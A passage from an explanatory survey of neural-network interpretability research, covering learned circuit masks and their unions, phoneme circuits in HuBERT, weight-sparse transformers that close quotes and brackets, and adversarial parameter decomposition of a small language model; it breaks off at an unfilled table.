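Unlike the search for sheaves, this method adds no random noise to the mask. Five training runs for the prepend circuit, each with a different random seed, produced identical masks. The method is therefore reliable, but the circuit may not be unique, since Chen and colleagues found very different masks for a single task once they penalised reuse.

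Circuit size also depends on λ. For copy, Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit and the full network give identical output probabilities.

| λ | Share of activations kept | Faithfulness on copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.228 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3% | 0.943 |
| 0.000001 | 29.8% | 0.999 |

The researchers used the middle setting for the copy circuit. They would have drawn its boundary elsewhere if they had weighed accuracy against size slightly differently, because nothing in the network marks where the circuit ends.

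### A check on compiled networks

Nobody knows the true circuits of the trained network, so Mondorf and colleagues first tested their method on networks with known circuits. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. A program for reverse, for example, makes each position attend to the position equally far from the other end of the string and copy its symbol. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights and puts each step in particular parts of the network.

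Mondorf and colleagues compiled programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap into small transformers for strings of four symbols. For copy, reverse and swap, the learned masks recovered every neuron in the compiled circuit. The compiled echo program was right only 42 per cent of the time, and its circuit reproduced both its correct and incorrect outputs with full faithfulness.

This is a useful test for errors in the method, but the compiled networks have only one to six layers and each performs a single edit. In the trained network, ten edits share the same modules and there may be backup routes, so the method could succeed on the compiled networks and still miss parts of the trained one. *CircuitTree*, the paper on speech sounds, wrongly describes these experiments as limited to toy models made with Tracr. The compiled networks were only a check, and all the results on overlap and union come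 from the trained 58-million-parameter network.

### What the circuits have in common

Each single-string circuit scored above 0.94 for faithfulness on its own edit. The researchers also ran each circuit on the other edits. The repeat circuit got 90 per cent of copy tasks right and the echo circuit 83 per cent, but the copy circuit could not repeat or echo. In principle, a network could repeat a string by running its copy circuit twice, but the copy circuit alone evidently lacks whatever would start the second pass.

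High scores across tasks can be misleading because many of the edits give partly the same answer. Swap changes only the first and last symbols, so copying a string of five symbols gets three of them right. The copy circuit's faithfulness on swap was 0.64 averaged over all tokens, but only 0.01 at the positions where the correct answers for copy and swap differ, because the circuit kept copying when the instruction was to swap.

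Circuit size also matters when interpreting these scores. The prepend circuit did well on all four two-string edits, but it was also the largest circuit, with 39 per cent of the activations. A larger circuit is more likely to contain the parts another edit needs, whether or not prepend uses them.

Most pairs of circuits shared 20 to 30 per cent of the nodes found in either circuit. Two random selections, each containing a fifth of the nodes, would share about 11 per cent, so the circuits overlap more than expected by chance. Part of the excess may arise because the single-string circuits all keep more of the decoder's cross-attention than of its other modules. The copy circuit, the smallest, lies largely inside the others.

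The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 36 to 42 per cent. These edits all rearrange a string without changing its length, so it would make sense for their circuits to share some nodes. Even so, the circuits did worse on one another's tasks than many pairs with less overlap. Circuits that share many nodes can still do different things, because the nodes that differ may determine what each circuit does.

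Overlap also depends on whether researchers count edges or weights. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) learned masks over both in GPT-2 small. Their circuits for choosing a reflexive pronoun by gender ("himself" or "herself") and by number ("herself" or "themselves") shared 18.3 per cent of their edges but only 0.9 per cent of their weights. They conjecture that the edges guide the task while the weights store the information it requires. If so, two circuits could use the same edges to do different things.

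### Two circuits in one mask

Some unions could perform edits that neither circuit could perform well alone, but they often lost an ability that one of the circuits had. The table gives examples of both.

| Union | New or improved edit | Accuracy of each circuit alone | Accuracy of the union | Loss on another edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat and reverse | echo | 6%, 0% | 78% | copy, from 90% to 80% |
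| swap and reverse | shift | 7%, 0% | 33% | reverse, from 96% to 45% |
| swap and repeat | reverse | 27%, 12% | 56% | repeat, from 86% to 0% |
| reverse and echo | swap | 1%, 8% | 27% | echo, from 93% to 6% |

The losses can occur even though the union contains every node of both circuits, because each mask was trained with the nodes outside it frozen. Adding the swap circuit to the repeat circuit unfreezes nodes that the repeat mask kept frozen, and their changing values reach the nodes that repeat depends on. A mask can therefore leave out a node either because it is irrelevant or because it interferes with the task.

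The order of the circuits matters too, although a union in ordinary set theory has no order. Nodes outside both circuits need an ablation value, and Mondorf and colleagues take it from the first circuit's task:

z_i = z̃_i(first task) if neither mask keeps node i; otherwise z_i keeps its normal value.

Suppose a node outside both circuits averages 0.2 on repeat examples and 0.9 on reverse examples. The node is frozen at 0.2 in "repeat and reverse" and at 0.9 in "reverse and repeat", so the two unions compute different functions even though they have the same mask. With zero ablation, the node would be frozen at zero in both unions, and the order would make no difference.

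These averages can also carry information about the task. Every example in the repeat data contains the instruction "repeat", so the average may still encode that the task is to repeat. Some of a union's behaviour may therefore come from the frozen nodes rather than the ones it keeps.

### Thirty-nine speech sounds

The circuits in *CircuitTree* (October 2026) come from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detects whether a recorded syllable contains a particular English phoneme, or speech sound. There are 15 circuits for vowels and 24 for consonants. The researchers found them with DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, so each circuit has masks over both weights and edges.

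*CircuitTree* reports that *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, the published version of the DiscoGP paper, found that a plain union of two GPT-2 circuits largely preserved both abilities. A plain union of the vowel circuits in HuBERT did much worse than running them separately. The researchers give two reasons. Some circuits keep 2 to 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20, so the union behaves like the denser circuit. The circuits also interfere with each other, because a weight needed to detect one phoneme can harm the detection of another.

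For the first problem, they rescale each circuit's mask, one matrix at a time. If d_i is the fraction of a matrix that circuit i keeps, its scale factor is

t / d_i, where t = (d_1 · d_2 · … · d_N)^(1/N),

with limits of 0.05 and 5. For two circuits with densities of 2 and 18 per cent, t is 6 per cent. The sparse circuit gets a factor of 3 and the dense one a factor of 1/3, which gives them equal total weight.

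To handle interference, they greedily try the union on one matrix at a time, starting near the input, and test every phoneme in the group. If each phoneme's F1 score, which accounts for both missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its score when run separately, the phonemes share that matrix from then on. Otherwise, the phonemes keep their previous masks for that matrix.

With many phonemes, the order of merging also matters. Adding one phoneme at a time to a growing group gave 77.9 per cent accuracy on the 15 vowels. Merging in pairs, then merging the pairs into fours and so on, needed fewer tests and gave 81.8 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the separate circuits. The tree in the method's name records which phonemes share which matrices. If two vowels can share a matrix but a third cannot join them, the first two still share it.

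The final system transcribes syllables made of a consonant and a vowel in either order. It was 64.8 per cent accurate with the merged circuits and 66.0 per cent accurate with all 39 circuits run separately. In the merged system, all the phonemes shared one mask in 30.3 per cent of the matrices, and at least some phonemes shared a mask in 99.5 per cent.

As the paper says, none of the 39 circuits can transcribe syllables alone. But when the researchers combine the answers of the separate circuits, the transcriptions are slightly more accurate than those of the merged version. The ability comes from the surrounding system, and merging only makes that system more compact. A separately trained circuit, the gate, decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The researchers then route the recording to the vowel and consonant modules and place the predicted sounds in a template that they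 wrote.

The 99.5 per cent figure measures how much sharing the circuits tolerate, because the procedure gives several phonemes the same mask and checks that the circuits still work. HuBERT may or may not use the shared weights for all those sounds in normal operation. The scale factors also strengthen or weaken HuBERT's connections, so the merged system is no longer a subgraph of the original network.

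### From a working union to a subroutine

The 78 per cent on echo is the most impressive of these results. Unlike an ordinary learned mask, the union was not trained on echo, so mask training cannot have created the ability directly in the way it did in Lepori and colleagues' random networks.

But the union cannot be doing echo by running repeat and reverse as subroutines. Repeat doubles a string's length and reverse leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of the two turns A B C D into A B C D D. Likewise, no sequence of swap and reverse can do shift, which should turn A B C D into B C D A. Applied to A B C D in any order and any number of times, swap and reverse can produce only A B C D, D B C A, D C B A and A C B D.

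A simpler explanation is that the union keeps more of the full network, which already does echo with 99.9 per cent accuracy. If the nodes of repeat and reverse cover most of what echo needs, the union will do echo whatever the two circuits do separately. A fair comparison would add random nodes to the repeat circuit instead of the reverse circuit's nodes, in the same number and from the same modules. If the random nodes raised echo accuracy nearly as much, that would show that the specific nodes in the reverse circuit hardly matter.

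Mondorf and colleagues tentatively suggest that adding the reverse circuit shifts the repeat circuit's activations towards a region that the network uses for another edit, echo. This explanation doesn't require subroutines either.

The network could still reuse smaller operations. To do echo, it has to keep writing after the end of the string, as it does for repeat, and find the last symbol, as it does for reverse. The repeat and reverse circuits might each contribute one of these operations. That would be a combination of parts, but the reusable parts would be the two operations, and the masks for whole edits would contain them along with much else.

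Copy is a better candidate for a subroutine. Its circuit lies largely inside the circuits for echo, repeat and swap, all of which can perform copy. We still lack a test that removes the copy circuit from the full network. Echo and repeat should fail if they use it, while edits that don't use it should still work. Csordás and colleagues ran this kind of test on addition and found two separate adders. Mondorf and colleagues' method does not guarantee that a circuit is complete, so a backup copier outside the mask could keep echo and repeat working even if they normally use the copy circuit.

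Even a clean result from that test would show only that the edits depend on the same nodes. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit learned from a mixture of two tasks contained parts of both tasks' separate mechanisms, with no sign of a new mechanism shared by both. One mask can contain two operations even if neither uses the other's output. To show that echo uses copy, researchers would also need to find the signal that passes between them. For example, they could patch in the copy circuit's output from a run on a different string and check whether the network then echoes the new string's last symbol.

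The losses do not prove the opposite. Joining the swap and repeat circuits destroyed the ability to repeat, which would be unexpected if each mask were a self-contained subroutine. But the full network contains all the same nodes and performs both edits, so something outside the two masks must keep them from interfering. It may be the mechanism that selects the right edit for each instruction. For the speech circuits, the researchers built a gate by hand to do the selecting.

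## Closing quotes and brackets in transformers trained with few weights

The networks in the earlier cases were not trained to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code so that almost every weight was zero. They hoped that each behaviour would then depend on a subgraph small enough to read in full, with single weights as its edges.

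### Keeping one weight in a thousand

An ordinary, or dense, transformer has few zero weights. Each neuron connects to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream, so the network can spread one concept over hundreds of channels without extra connections. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron has only a few connections, and spreading a concept out uses up weights needed elsewhere. Training should therefore favour networks that keep a concept in one channel and use few neurons per operation.

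Gao and colleagues enforce the limit after every training step:

W ← Top_k(W + ΔW),

where ΔW is the usual update to a weight matrix, and Top_k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A zero weight can return later if its update is large enough. Over the first half of training, k falls from the full size of the matrix to its final value, which in the sparsest models leaves about one weight in a thousand. The models also zero all but the largest quarter of the activations at many points. A separate dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, which saves the sparse weights from memorising common pairs.

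Each node is a neuron, a read from or write to one residual channel, or a single query, key or value channel of an attention head. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token. Guessing between the two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled and shifted the circuit's logits, which makes the target easier to reach.

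Gao and colleagues set each removed node to its average value over general training text. They prefer this to patching between paired prompts because patching misses whatever both prompts share. For instance, if both prompts use the same variable name, patching misses the nodes that copy the name.

### The quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

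| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Write the two kinds of opening mark to separate residual channels |
| First neuron, layer 0 | Detects a quotation mark: positive for either kind |
| Second neuron, layer 0 | Classifies the mark: positive for double, negative for single |
| Head 82, layer 10 | Uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, and copies the value to the current position |
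| Output | A positive value favours the closing double mark, a negative one the closing single mark |

If d_j is the detector's value at position j, t_j the classifier's value and q the query, the head writes

output = Σ_j A_j t_j, where A_j = exp(q·d_j) / Σ_i exp(q·d_i).

Suppose d is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and q is 5. The opening mark then gets about 94 per cent of the attention, and the head writes 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one. The distance between the opening mark and the end of the string hardly matters as long as the match is strong.

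The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to quotation marks whatever the current token is. Fixing the query at one value throughout the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that the two neurons and the head's two channels (one for queries and keys, one for values) have. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could plausibly trace this circuit from its weights without knowing the task. One of its nodes also kept its meaning across all the training text. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked that node as a good example, and not every node is so consistent.

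### Counting brackets by averaging

In the second task, the model must close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". Each opening bracket's embedding writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to make a bracket detector. The head that contains this channel has a query near zero, so it attends equally to every token. What it writes is therefore an average:

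depth signal = (number of opening brackets so far) / (number of tokens so far).

A head in layer 4 uses this signal as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned term in the softmax that absorbs attention when no match is strong enough. The sink turns the graded signal into a binary one, because the head writes a value that favours "]]" if the signal outweighs the sink and almost nothing if it doesn't.

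The name "depth signal" is generous, because the formula measures how densely opening brackets occur. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it makes these predictions:

| Input | Tokens | Opening brackets | Signal | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

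Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of failure. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]". Long nested lists made the unpruned model predict "]", and the errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. Tests on short lists alone would have given no reason to expect either mistake.

| | Quotation mark | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| What operations does it perform? | Detect a mark, classify it, copy the class | Detect brackets, average, apply a threshold |
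| What role do they play? | The detector determines where the head attends; the classifier determines what it copies | The average estimates nesting; the threshold decides between the two endings |
| What algorithm do they form? | Find the opening mark and repeat its type | Predict "]]" if opening brackets are dense enough |

In the quotation circuit, the two neurons work in parallel and the head multiplies their results together. The bracket circuit has two heads in series, and the first supplies the second's query, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues called Q-composition. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses K-composition, as the induction circuit does. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head searches for that name and copies the type.

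The bracket circuit needed more simplification by hand. Its published form has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. They judged these parts redundant and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. In one check, replacing an omitted attention layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier head's output raised the model's loss about a sixth as much as zeroing the contribution did.

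### Small circuits and faithful ones

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Part of this gap arises because size was measured in edges, and ten nodes that read from ten others have 100 edges in a dense network but perhaps three in a sparse one. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, in models trained on simple stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

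The pruning target tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since the circuit must reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen. To test whether it is necessary, Gao and colleagues froze the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting the few edges of the quotation circuit makes the model fail.

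Circuits have not proved necessary in every test. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained their own weight-sparse version of GPT-2 small and tested circuits for four tasks. For two of them, including the name task, removing the circuit barely reduced the model's preference for the right answer, or even increased it. Backups like those in the original name circuit could cause this, as could a pruning method that selects the wrong nodes.

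Drori's other results make the second explanation plausible. In one task the model had to complete phrases such as "when Rita went out," with "she" or "he", and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. Drori then changed the required answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The ability was created by choosing what to remove, as in Lepori and colleagues' random networks.

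Pruned circuits also generalised differently from their models. Drori's simplified name task used prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun either by finding the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits scored close to zero on these same-gender prompts.

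Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suspects that Gao and colleagues' mean ablation would have given more faithful ones, with perhaps 100 nodes for the pronoun task. These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The evidence for the bracket circuit is better, because it correctly predicted the unpruned model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, a test that Drori's circuits failed. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day.

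### What sparse training costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable ability. Much of this inefficiency arises because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, versus about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to match dense ones in efficiency.

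Removing more weights from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

In follow-up work, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models of similar size on a narrower problem, predicting steps of short logical proofs. The models had about 416 million weights, up to 90 per cent of them zero. Some proofs used a single rule, such as "p and q", and others combined rules, as in "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined proofs contained components that the single-rule circuits lacked. Ablating those components in a sparse model reduced accuracy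 on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule ones. A union of the single-rule circuits would therefore omit components that the network uses to join them.

Even in a sparse model, most weights are hard to describe briefly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in a text the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 per cent. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. For a pair of story models, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse one and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. These rules describe where a weight matters, but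 not what it contributes to an algorithm.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

Findings from a network trained to be legible may have little bearing on ordinary ones, because a shortage of weights could push it towards algorithms that a dense network does not need. Deleting weights from a network after training does not make it legible. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in a dense vision transformer required 19.8 per cent of its nodes, and after 70 per cent of the weights were removed, they required about one percentage point more.

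Gao and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully interpret the most capable models. They suggest that sparse models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, could still show researchers what to look for, because sparse and dense transformers may share the same basic circuit patterns. As early evidence, they report that sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models do. This is weak support, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict. The long-list failure is better evidence because dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, though they might make it for another reason, such as losing information about distant tokens.

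The most direct attempt links a sparse model to a dense one that was already trained. The researchers trained the sparse model with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Training penalised translation errors, as well as wrong predictions in hybrid runs that started in one model and finished in the other. The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

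The first test gave both models a string with a double opening quote and shifted the sparse model's quote classifier towards "single". Translating this change into the dense model sharply raised its probability of closing with a single quote. The second test changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from "return True", which does not. The dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker.

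Both tests show that the dense model uses information that corresponds to a sparse channel, but not that it computes or reads that information by the same steps as the sparse model. They therefore support a semantic interpretation of the dense model more than an algorithmic one. Sheng and Fu compared the steps more directly and found little overlap between the connections in dense and sparse circuits. But they also found that overlap between attention heads could look high or low depending on how they broke ties, and separately trained networks can put the same operation in different places.

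*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) shows how a dense network could obscure a legible computation. The researchers limited activations rather than weights, allowing only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer to fire on each token. Half of the circuits they extracted for single predictions had 12 neurons or fewer. They then trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because they forced this compression by making the dense MLP smaller, the result shows that such mixing can happen, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

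Yan and colleagues avoid the separate sparse model by approximating each of a dense model's weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way and fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model matched the loss of their sparse-trained model (3.44 against 3.45) with the same number of nonzero weights and less than 1 per cent of the training text. They also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but only to one matrix at a time.

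## Circuits made of parameter components in a small language model

Gao and colleagues made a model readable by training it with few weights. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find a better way to divide the weights of an ordinary trained model. On any one input, much of what a network's weights can do makes no difference. For example, a matrix that responds to some direction in the residual stream has no effect when the stream contains nothing along that direction. Portions of the weights that are needed together on many inputs are candidates for the network's mechanisms. They don't have to match heads, neurons or layers, because training adjusts all the weights at once, regardless of those boundaries.

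*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the approach. Each component was a vector as long as the network's full list of weights, so a hundred components took up a hundred times the network's memory. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes tests on three toy models whose algorithms the researchers already knew. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) used smaller pieces and identified which were needed for an input by removing random amounts of them. Goodfire attributed the change to earlier methods being too brittle and computationally demanding to go beyond toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, November 2025) used the newer method to recover the two-step induction circuit in a toy transformer.

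In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging removals. They applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

### Dividing a matrix into pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece U_c V_cᵀ has a read direction, V_c, and a write direction, U_c. It takes the dot product of its input with V_c and multiplies U_c by the result. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that use overlapping directions. The remainder, Δ, is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces. Training keeps Δ small, and the method always treats it as removable. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents. A full parameter component is a group of subcomponents that belong to one mechanism and may come from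 several matrices.

A second network, also a transformer, reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance g at each position in the text. An importance of 1 means that the piece must stay, and 0 means that it should be removable. The method then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength, including none.

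Training penalises the divergence between the masked model's output probabilities and the original model's. It uses two sets of values for r. One set is random, and an adversarial optimiser produces the other by adjusting r step by step to maximise the divergence.

Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that each input needs few pieces. On its own, this penalty would allow two unrelated mechanisms to share a piece. If a piece serves one mechanism at 500 positions and a second mechanism at 500 other positions, splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 1,000. The method therefore adds a penalty proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is a piece's total importance. This expression is about 9,970 for the shared piece and about 8,970 for the two separate pieces together, so the added penalty favors splitting.

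### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose a model's output is 5 on some input, and two components, A and B, contribute +3 and −3.

| Component A | Component B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 5 |
| Removed | Removed | 5 |
| Removed | Kept | 2 |
| Kept | Removed | 8 |

The output is 5 only because A and B cancel each other. A test that removes everything outside the circuit at once would find that neither matters, and an account that omits both would miss the cancellation. VPD also tests the last two rows and everything in between, so it has to mark both as important.

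A more serious problem with the weaker test is that components can pass it without revealing anything about the network. For every text in a dataset, someone could invent a component that produces the right output for that text and call all the other components unimportant. Each output would be perfect with the others removed, but the components would only be a lookup table. They would fail VPD's test, because the components for other texts could be partly or fully on at the same time and would ruin the output.

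The stricter test also matters for combining circuits. Suppose the pieces that one input needs are joined with the pieces that another needs. The union contains everything the first input needs, and the rest is supposed to be harmless on that input, so the union should still give the right output there. The same holds for the second input. Mondorf and colleagues' masks had no such guarantee, and joining the masks for swap and repeat destroyed the ability to repeat. If VPD's condition held perfectly, researchers could merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole tasks.

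Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, however. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, with random signs. Their total is typically around 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such circuits as important, so in their evaluations the adversary must use the same choices for a whole batch of texts. This makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text.

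### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on general text, then divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these ended up in use, and the average position needed 205 of those, or 2.1 per cent.

The table gives the loss under each way of setting the masks, always without Δ. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

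| Masks | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths for unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as strengths | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the needed pieces raises the loss by 0.23, to a level the model had early in training. If the other pieces were unneeded, removing them would not raise the loss. Keeping them at random strengths also gives a lower loss than removing them, so some of them must still be useful.

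The adversary exposes a larger problem. The next table shows the divergence from the original model after searches of different lengths.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, although the adversary has changed only what the method labelled as removable.

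The decomposition is thus faithful to the model in ordinary use and under a short search for damaging removals, but it does not meet the method's definition of faithfulness. This weakens the argument for merging explanations, since some unions could be among the damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that, in practice, the decomposition needs to withstand only the removals researchers are likely to make. They don't know how much robustness that requires, but they suspect much more is achievable.

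### One attention pattern in several heads

The model's second attention layer gives the clearest reason to divide weights this way. One of its six heads puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and most of the others also attend to recent tokens. A circuit made of heads would need a separate node for each of these heads.

Since the query and key matrices are sums of pieces, the attention score between positions i and j in head h is a sum over pairs of pieces:

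score_h(i, j) = Σ_{c,c′} (V_cᵀ x_i) · (U_c^hᵀ R_{i−j} U_{c′}^h) · (V_{c′}ᵀ x_j).

The first factor is what query piece c reads at the current position, and the last is what key piece c′ reads at the earlier one. The middle factor measures how well their write directions match in head h, with a rotation R that depends on the distance between the positions. Only this factor differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can produce similar attention in several heads.

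One pair of query and key pieces accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens. The query piece is important at 96.7 per cent of positions and the key piece at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, the two match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query pieces one at a time, and only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution removed that attention from every head that had a moderate or large amount of it.

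The ablation matters because any query piece can extend over all six heads by construction, so nonzero weights in several heads are only weak evidence that those heads share a computation. However, the method does not force pieces to spread out evenly. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in two heads, where it interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there".

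The same heads also attend to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, using the previous-token query piece with a second key piece that is important at 16 per cent of positions. The previous-token operation therefore can't be identified with a single head, because it spans more than one head and those heads also do other things.

It is less clear why the model uses several heads for one attention pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read and found that they overlap little more than random matrices do, and sometimes less. The layer may therefore be copying more information about recent tokens than one head could carry, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

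### From "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a computation through all four layers by building attribution graphs with pieces as nodes. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers adjusted the importances for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks, and 150 pieces remained.

Two parallel pathways contribute most to the prediction. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and reaches the value matrix of the last attention layer, which copies information about being female to the position of "lost". Its query and key pieces are active almost everywhere, so this pathway relies on general attention to the previous token. Ablating its final attention piece in the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost" and passes through the first and third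 MLPs, which raise the probability of a pronoun.

The researchers then repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks and got a graph of only six pieces, nearly all from the same two pathways. The table shows the probability of "her" with each graph.

| Graph | Masked by importance alone | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

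The six-piece graph does very well by the usual standards. It gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model does, and it also works on "The lady lost her crown". But the adversary can destroy the prediction using pieces the graph leaves out, because the six pieces do not suppress pathways that favour other words. In a post about their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say this casts doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods, which have no adversary.

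That doubt is more about completeness than about the two pathways. They also dominate the larger graph, and the "his" result confirms one of them in the full model, but it does not follow that everything else is irrelevant. The larger graph is also incomplete, since the adversary still lowers its result to 0.443, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

For "The prince lost his crown", the adversarial graph has 160 pieces, including 95 of the first graph's 150 at the same positions. The small graph for "prince" also has six pieces. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with only those six, the model output "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

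A second case shows attention layers working in series. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The second attention layer brings information about the opening bracket to the current position, where it helps form a query in the third layer that searches for opening delimiters. Two MLP pieces then help select the kind of bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated both, the probability of ">" fell to 0.046 and other delimiters became more likely, so the model still had information that something needed closing. This graph has 158 pieces, compared with 7 nodes in Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing lists. The tasks differ, but the contrast gives some idea of how much sparse training reduces circuit size.

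### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a piece has the role its label describes, changing its write direction should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with the direction for the token "o", multiplied by an adjustable strength. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

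The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured unwanted changes in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and in text generally.

| Method | Nearby text | Text generally |
|---|---|---|
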